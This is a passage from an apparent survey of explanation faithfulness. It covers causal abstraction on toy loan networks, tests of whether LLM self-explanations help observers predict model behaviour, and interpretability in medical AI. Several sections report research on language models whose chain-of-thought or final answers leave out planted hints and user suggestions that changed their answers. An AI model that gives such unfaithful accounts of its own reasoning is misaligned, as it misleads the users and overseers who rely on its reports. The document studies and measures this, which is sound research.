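According to the first description, the network counts the marks and subtracts any beyond the first. According to the second, one direction records whether there are any marks, and this alone determines the score. The other direction distinguishes zero, one and two marks but has no effect. Both descriptions pass every swap, yet they disagree about whether the network uses its count of the marks to reach the score.

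Both descriptions give every applicant the same score, so one could see them as the same computation in two coordinate systems, like a position given in miles or kilometres. One argument for describing the computation in terms of individual units is that the network applies max(0, z) to each unit separately, so the count in u1 is a real stage of the calculation. This supports the first description of how the network computes the hidden layer, but doesn't settle how best to describe what the output layer does with it.

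*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case of this problem in research on real networks. Two teams studied the same task and produced apparently valid explanations of the same model, but a third team pointed out that the two proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

Causal abstraction faces a further difficulty if the mapping τ is unrestricted. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four yes-or-no inputs. One system checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then compares the two results. Another computes the final answer at the intermediate stage and then copies it to the output. A one-to-one recoding of the second system's intermediate values turns it into the first. If such recodings are allowed, the same system can count both as having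 finished the calculation at the intermediate stage and as still having a step left.

In a large network, this freedom may be almost unlimited. Suppose a layer has a different pattern of activations for every input. An unrestricted mapping can treat each pattern as a label for its input, and can match the new combinations that swaps create to unused patterns that lead to the required output. Any algorithm that gives the right answers would then pass the test, but only because the mapping itself performed the algorithm's computation. Philosophers have long made similar "triviality arguments" against the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects the two.

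The usual remedy is to restrict the mapping, for example to rotations. This rules out the most contrived cases, but a network might store something in a more complicated way that a restricted mapping would miss. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A mapping fitted to some inputs should then have to work on others, which a table of labels wouldn't do. A mapping also can't recover information that a layer has lost. The "either" network's hidden layer has the same activations whichever mark an applicant has, so no mapping could show that it stores the two marks separately.

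### Whether one true inner explanation exists

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains a unique inner explanation, which they call its ur-explanation. The ur-explanation is the ideal account of the network's behaviour on a range of inputs, given in terms of the structures it learned in training. They consider an explanation faithful to the network's inner steps to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

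They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. They argue that successful networks' accurate predictions about new data would also be a miracle unless the networks' representations corresponded roughly to things in the world, so there must be an explanation inside to find. They then apply the argument to the researcher's own explanation. If it predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave like representations when someone intervenes on them, they think a failure to match the ur-explanation at least approximately would be a remarkable coincidence.

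The first step gives some reason to think that networks that generalise well have an inner structure worth finding, but little reason to think that only one explanation describes it. Both descriptions of the "either" network predict every activation and the result of every swap, so by the second step each should approximately match the ur-explanation. But they differ on whether the network uses its count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could treat all such descriptions as versions of a single explanation. That would keep the explanation unique, but it would no longer settle whether the network uses its count.

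The argument is even weaker for single predictions, because it starts from a network's general success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may have memorised some answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb, and the refusal an applicant disputes could be one of those cases.

If several explanations pass, researchers need another way to choose between them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend virtues from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to change without making the explanation worse. Simplicity favours the second description of the "either" network, because that description can omit the count and include only the rule that the network refuses anyone with a mark. An engineer who needs to predict what happens when u1 fails will still prefer the first description.

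*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which Ayonrinde co-wrote, takes an approach that fits this situation better. It defines faithfulness relative to a chosen error measure and range of inputs, and looks for the simplest explanation that is faithful enough. It also treats the division of a network into layers as an implementation choice, since the same computation can be spread over more or fewer layers. The approach requires a stated standard for comparing explanations, but doesn't require that only one explanation meet it.

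The lack of a unique explanation is less of a problem for reports of an intervention's result. "The network still refuses her when we remove the debt" is true of the "either" network under both descriptions. But whether "the network refused her because it counted two marks" is true depends on the description, so a bank that says this should also say which intervention it means.

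## Explanations that help someone predict the model, including those a model writes itself

When a bank uses a neural network to refuse a loan, the applicant will mostly want to know what the network would do if her file were different, such as if she had paid off her debt. The bank can rerun the network to find out, but a good explanation might let her predict the answer herself. Many researchers judge explanations by whether they make such predictions possible, a property they call simulatability. On this view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. It need not match the network's internal steps, so simulatability is an alternative to criteria that require such a match.

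### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) credits a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim with the idea of judging explanations by whether they help users predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal evaluated explanations this way in 2020. Later work often replaced the human users with language models, which can make thousands of predictions cheaply.

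*Self-CTRL* (2026) illustrates the criterion with a language model's explanation that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor rule to follow, but the explanation is very good if it is accurate, because a reader can tell when the model will refuse harmless requests and when it will accept dangerous ones. The criterion is also stricter than usefulness, since random highlights that help people spot a system's wrong answers wouldn't help them predict its next output.

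In the usual test, an observer sees an input, the model's output and a related input, and predicts the output for the related input. The observer then predicts again after reading the explanation, and any improvement measures how much the explanation helped. Suppose an observer knows that the bank uses the "either" network or the "both" network, and that it refused the applicant with both marks. The observer can only guess the decision for someone with one mark. An explanation that one mark is enough for a refusal lets the observer predict every decision correctly.

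An observer who already predicts well has little room to improve, so researchers can divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made the observer's predictions perfect, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative number means it misled the observer.

### Eighteen language models as classifiers

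This formula comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested the self-explanations of 18 language models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a description of a case, chose between two answers and explained its choice. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records, with questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave and whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars.

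For the six tables, each related input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. There were 1,000 pairs of cases per dataset, 7,000 in all, and five language models acted as observers. They predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% of the time with them:

(0.8205 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) = 0.0955 / 0.275 ≈ 0.347

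GPT-5.2's explanations therefore removed about a third of the observers' errors. The normalised gain was positive for every model, from 11.0% for the smallest version of Qwen 3 to 36.5% for a small version of Gemma 3. Larger models had larger gains within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

The results varied more between datasets. Averaged over the models, the gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. One version of Gemma 3 had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers predicted its choices better without its explanations.

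Some errors were unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would get a gain of 77.8% for one version of Qwen 3 and 91.0% for one version of Gemma 3. The actual gains were about 35%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

An explanation was classed as "highly misleading" if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, and the figure for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%. The label is a little strong, since observers who would have been wrong without the explanation also count.

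One failure came from the driving dilemmas. A car with no brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the two male doctors, male executive and other man inside it, or swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude's explanation was based on a principle of not actively causing harm, and GPT-5.2's was that a car should generally keep its course rather than swerve into people.

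Mayne and colleagues then swapped the victims' sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. The models' stated principles still favoured continuing, but both models chose to swerve, again killing the men. A reader who relied on either explanation would have predicted the wrong choice, although each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

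### Predicting well without describing the process

An explanation can predict every decision a network makes and still be wrong about the process, as with the one-unit formula for the "either" network. A language model's explanations may also help observers predict the model for reasons unrelated to how it reached its answer.

One such reason may be that an explanation supports the model's original answer and so leads observers to expect that answer again. When the model's answer to the related case stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. With an explanation, they did so 12% to 20% of the time.

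Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would work as well by replacing each model's explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family, or both models if the family had only two.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
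| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Claude's stressed her low pay and junior post given her age and education. For a similar employee with a further degree and more time at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted staying and Claude predicted leaving. All five observers predicted both answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

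But the table also shows that explanations written by other models provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Those explanations can't be reports of the process that produced the answer. They may still describe it fairly well, since models trained on similar text may weigh the same facts in similar ways. Most of the predictive value therefore doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself.

The evidence for such knowledge is also mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it after training on the same data. This task differs from writing an explanation, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the advantage in the table is small enough that it may not appear in every setting.

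### True explanations that don't help

A true explanation can fail the test because the observer lacks other information. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model judges that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights, 2 grams and 1 gram. The observer must then predict whether the model will judge that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation describes the method correctly, but the observer also needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

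Explanations may also help readers less when they can already predict the model well. In the experiment with 18 models, explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker observers by 11 or 12 percentage points but that of the two stronger ones by only about 5, because the stronger observers already predicted better without them. The explanations were of the same kind, so the difference comes from the readers.

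Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write detailed explanations of their own odd behaviour. These explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of changing the prompt, but made strong observers' predictions worse. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the strong observers needed them less.

A gain of 0 therefore shows only that the explanation didn't improve this reader's predictions, and the explanation may still be true. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the test with people as well as language models, which matters if the explanations are meant for people.

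### Planting an influence to see whether the model mentions it

An older kind of test adds something to the input that shouldn't affect the right answer. If the addition changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues applied this test to chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They found that additions such as a supposed expert's suggested answer could change a model's answer even when its reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues reported that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

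*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key and 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own previous answer.

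These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's version, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Even when two automatic judges scored the same responses, one gave an average of 69.7% across all 12 models and the other gave 82.6%.

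Whether a model's reasoning discloses the influence of a hint also depends on where the hint appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their political views, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor it if the same text came from a tool. The reasoning was also less likely to state this if the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary.

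A model's final answer may leave out an influence that its reasoning mentions, so an applicant who sees only the answer could miss it. Using a rough keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues' *Did the Model Use That?* tested final answers from 11 leading models by asking each model to state what information its answer had relied on. A user's suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in four attempts when it didn't. Nine of the models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases.

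The other two mentioned suggestions more often, including some that had not affected their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of those that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it credited and the share of other suggestions it correctly left out. GPT-5.5's score is (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, at the top of the range for the 11 models. A model that answered at random would score 0.50.

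Training can improve this. Zhou and colleagues removed the suggestions, recorded whether the answers changed, and trained four smaller models to report the result. Their scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. When a model was instead trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50. Training only on users' suggestions made models worse at crediting other sources, such as retrieved documents.

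This definition of influence has a familiar problem with overdetermined answers. If a model would have given the suggested answer anyway, Zhou and colleagues count the suggestion as having no influence, even if the model did use it. By the same rule, when the "either" network refuses the applicant with both marks, neither mark would count as an influence, and an explanation that truthfully mentioned one of them would count as an error.

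When an explanation omits something that influenced the answer, the omission also doesn't show how the explanation was produced. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small language models questions with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. The sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When the models were then prompted to explain their answers, three of the four tested cited the sentence as a cause in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The computation that produced the explanation may not have used the sentence, or it may have used it without mentioning it. Both would produce the same text, and Eftekharizadeh's experiments inside the models did not settle which was right.

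In either case, though, the explanation fails someone who needs to know why the model gave its answer, because it leaves out a fact that changed the answer.

### Which inputs count as related

Self-explanations look much worse in the planted-influence tests than in the results for the 18 classifiers, partly because the two kinds of test use different related inputs. Mayne and colleagues point out that a planted-influence test is a prediction test with a single related input, which differs from the original only in the planted influence. Suppose a bank's chatbot reads a loan file with a note from a colleague recommending refusal, refuses the loan and cites the applicant's missed payment. This explanation could predict the chatbot's decisions well when facts about the applicant change but fail when someone removes the note.

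The loan networks show how much the choice can change the score. Suppose the bank uses the "either" network but falsely tells the observer from earlier that only missed payments count. The observer still knows only that the network refused the applicant with both marks. Without the explanation, the observer guesses at random for anyone with one mark and correctly predicts a loan for anyone with a clean record.

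| Related files used in the test | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment only | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| High debt only | 50% | 0% | −1 |
| Both of these and a clean record | 67% | 67% | 0 |

A false explanation gets a perfect score if the test changes only the debt. No formula can correct for this, because the score contains no information about files outside the test.

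Mayne and colleagues chose real records partly to avoid nonsensical cases. When they applied an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a record of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Methods that insert random words often change nothing relevant. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead keeps the same text and asks the model a new question about it.

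Changing two features at once lets us test how they combine, but it can also obscure the cause of a failure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, but that an otherwise identical Black executive who was divorced did not. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it omitted at least one feature that mattered, but we can't tell which from this pair of cases. Across the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when race or sex changed.

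In another experiment with one model, the gain fell as the related cases became less similar to the original. The gain was also lower on a set of questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4% for one model and 2.9% for another.

Karvonen and colleagues studied very different inputs, taken from real conversations. An automated investigator searched the conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 wrote that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

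Karvonen and colleagues tested self-explanations from two models and found that they did not help observers predict the effects of such edits unless the models had special training. They suggest that the kind of task may explain why the earlier results were positive. A patient's record lists the facts that could matter, but the cause of an odd answer may be something nobody would think to mention. In another of their cases, a model asked to choose two shows from a list always picked *Phineas and Ferb* and cited the show's fame in its reasoning. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

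Training results also depend on which related inputs are used. Hase and Potts rewarded a model for reasoning that helped an observer predict its answers to related inputs. The observer's score rose by 35 points when the related input was the same question without a planted hint, but by only 2 when the related inputs were varied questions on the same topic. The two scores measure slightly different things, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one.

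A bank can at least test an explanation on related inputs that suit the person asking for it. An applicant needs an explanation that predicts decisions on files she could later submit, such as one with her debt paid off. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs one that predicts what happens when only the applicant's ethnicity changes. An explanation that omits ethnicity could pass the applicant's test and fail the auditor's, and averaging its accuracy over both kinds of file could hide the failure.

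## Accuracy without explanation in medicine and other high-stakes decisions

A bank that can't find an explanation that passes these tests can replace its network with a model simple enough to read, or keep the network and rely on its record of correct decisions. In medicine, patients can die as a result of this choice. Suppose one system finds 90 of every 100 cancers, but nobody can say why it flags a particular scan. Another finds 85, with the same number of false alarms, and gives a reason that a doctor can check. A hospital that chooses the second system will miss cancer in 50 more of every 1,000 patients who have it.

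Researchers faced a similar choice in the mid-1990s, when a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's features into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers chose to use logistic regression.

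### The argument for putting accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't insist on explanations at the expense of accuracy. His argument starts from how little doctors know about why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works.

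Theories about mechanisms are also often wrong, and some have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually refuted this. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than the control group.

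Such trials can establish whether a treatment works even when nobody knows why, so London considers their findings more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. A doctor's reasoning is also not much more transparent than a network's. When a patient differs from the people in a trial, the doctor has to judge how age or other illnesses will affect the treatment, and may not be able to say what that judgement is based on. Zerilli similarly puts humans in the same category as deep networks, whose workings can't be inspected step by step.

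Less accurate systems harm patients by missing diseases and prompting unnecessary tests. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it is in medicine, validated accuracy should come first, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

London thinks a high score on old data is not enough, so developers should test a system on several datasets and then compare it with standard care in trials that follow patients over time. Regulators should restrict the system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. The argument doesn't extend to fields such as bridge-building, where engineers know the relevant causes well enough to explain their decisions.

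The comparison with drugs is imperfect because when we don't know why a network flags a scan, we don't understand the instrument itself, whereas not knowing why aspirin relieves pain is a gap in our knowledge of the body. Aspirin is the same compound in every hospital, but a network may be responding to something that varies between hospitals, such as the make of the scanner. If so, a trial in one hospital is a poor guide to the network's accuracy in another.

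### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque systems with a theory they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. What separates reliability from a run of luck is how likely the next results are to be right:

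P(next results right | reliable process) > P(next results right | earlier results right by luck)

Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare a system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and check that its results aren't artefacts of the model's assumptions. The system's past successes and failures also count, as does expert judgement. Such evidence could give a doctor reason to trust a system that calculates chemotherapy doses.

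The inequality is a weak requirement by itself. A process that is right 60% of the time satisfies it if chance would give 50%, but no doctor would accept a chemotherapy dose from a process with that error rate. How reliable a system must be depends on how much harm an error would do.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can solve the problem of trust. An explanation method is usually another algorithm, so someone who relies on its heat map needs a reason to think that the map represents the network. But their own theory suggests that if a method has a good record in tests of faithfulness, people can be justified in believing its explanations without following every step that produced them. They also add transparency to their list of evidence and call it necessary for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.

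They also distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction doesn't settle which course is better. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) take up this gap in a reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

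### The asthma rule

The pneumonia project tested neural networks alongside a method that produced if-then rules, which were less accurate than the networks but easy to read. On one dataset, this method learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The project rejected the networks because of that rule.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. But the researchers wanted to use the model's predictions to decide whom to admit. A model that rated people with asthma as low-risk could have led hospitals to send home some of the patients who most needed care.

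Nobody found the rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too, since it was in the data. They knew several ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma, such as removing that feature and retraining. But they worried that there might be other patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

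More testing on past patients would not have exposed the problem, because those with asthma had received the same intensive care and a low predicted risk would have been accurate for them.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more flexible kind of readable model:

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, g(p) is its log odds, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The loan networks' scores have the same form, A + B − AB for the "either" network and AB for the "both" network. On 14,199 pneumonia patients, the readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Neural networks had earlier beaten logistic regression by about 0.02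 on this dataset, so the readable model closed most of that gap.

The asthma pattern appeared again, and this time an expert could correct it by deleting or redrawing one curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network is believed to have learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them. The worry about unknown patterns therefore seems justified, and reading a simpler model of the same data did not reveal them all.

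London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, which could help a hospital find patients who need more than that. But it couldn't predict who would die without treatment, because the data didn't record enough about the treatment each patient had received. On this view, the lesson is to validate a system for the exact decision it will inform.

This is a good diagnosis of the error, but discovering it this way would have put patients at risk. Validating the decision to send patients home would have meant sending some home, including people with asthma. Reading one rule revealed the danger before anyone was at risk. Someone who already suspected the problem could have changed the asthma entry in a patient's record and rerun the network, but the readable model was valuable because it gave the researchers a suspicion they might not otherwise have had.

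### Chest X-rays and shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what they learned. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources as a shortcut to the right answer.

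The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the networks' complexity wasn't the cause.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. They next trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added or removed the letters and changed the edges.

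DeGrave and colleagues also edited the X-rays. Swapping the text markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position. The team published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, reported that the models ignored clinically significant signs in favour of text markers and patient positioning.

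The test in Spain showed that something was wrong, without any explanation of the predictions. But such tests can miss shortcuts that work in many hospitals. The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from both sources. If more men than women in both places had COVID-19, a network could use the patient's sex to do well in both without detecting any disease.

The same thing can happen to the bank. If every file in its test data has either no marks or both marks, the "either" and "both" networks will be equally accurate on that data, so the test can't show which one treats applicants with a single mark correctly.

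DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for using such systems on patients. Their experiments support a slightly different requirement, that developers search for shortcuts. Heat maps helped identify possible shortcuts, but editing the images provided the strongest evidence.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanations are the wrong remedy for opaque models. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model, so post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell which group their case is in.

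An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple formula to approximate COMPAS, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so the formula could depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

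Rudin defines an explanation as a stand-in for a whole model. The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to these stand-ins, but not to every explanation of a single prediction. "The network refused you and would have lent to you without the debt" can be exactly true of the "both" network and the applicant with both marks, even though nobody could reconstruct the network from that statement.

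Rudin has a separate objection to counterfactual explanations of this kind. People who make high-stakes decisions often need to combine the model's output with information that isn't in the database. For example, a judge may know that a crime was unusually serious. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account. A judge could see this omission in a readable model, but not in the COMPAS score or in a counterfactual about age or past arrests.

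Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. An algorithm called CORELS looks for a short list of rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. On data from Broward County in Florida, the algorithm produced a list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. This list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of 130-entry forms will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

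The pneumonia research partly supports Rudin. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and their readable model nearly matched the best opaque one (AUC 0.7833 versus 0.7835). But it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to take in at once. It is readable mainly one patient at a time, because a doctor can sort the terms by how much each adds to that patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 are relevant.

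Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains on images, but argues that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on the task, and someone has to build a good interpretable model to find out. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least making sellers report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

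London's argument gives little reason to oppose such a rule, because the rule would never require a hospital to give up accuracy. London does warn that readable models can mislead people into treating associations as causes, and Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own model. The disagreement is about tasks where interpretable models are still less accurate. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) answers the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, and that a more accurate system saves no lives if doctors won't use it.

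### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Much of the case for explanations assumes that a doctor who sees a bad reason will reject the prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

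The explanations described in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* were heat maps of the chest X-ray. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without any help, and the table shows the change from that figure.

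| Predictions shown | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points of accuracy lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit, but it does rule out a full recovery, because clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps were still 9.1 points less accurate than without any help (interval 4.9 to 13.2). Unfaithful maps don't fully explain this result, because the maps pointed to the wrong parts of the X-ray, as faithful maps of this model should, and clinicians still followed the predictions.

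Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned in 2021 that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model detected there. Doctors have to work that out themselves, and they tend to assume that the model detected what they would have seen. In an extreme example from Rudin, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same for one photograph of a dog. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended validating models thoroughly instead of relying on explanations of individual predictions.

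More recent evidence is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people found counterfactual images more understandable and satisfying than two kinds of heat map. These people weren't medical experts, and finding an explanation satisfying doesn't mean it helps someone catch errors.

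Positive results can also depend on leaving out bad advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations made people more accurate, but all the advice in the study was correct. An explanation that only persuaded people to agree with the advice would also improve accuracy in such a test.

### What a large trial can settle

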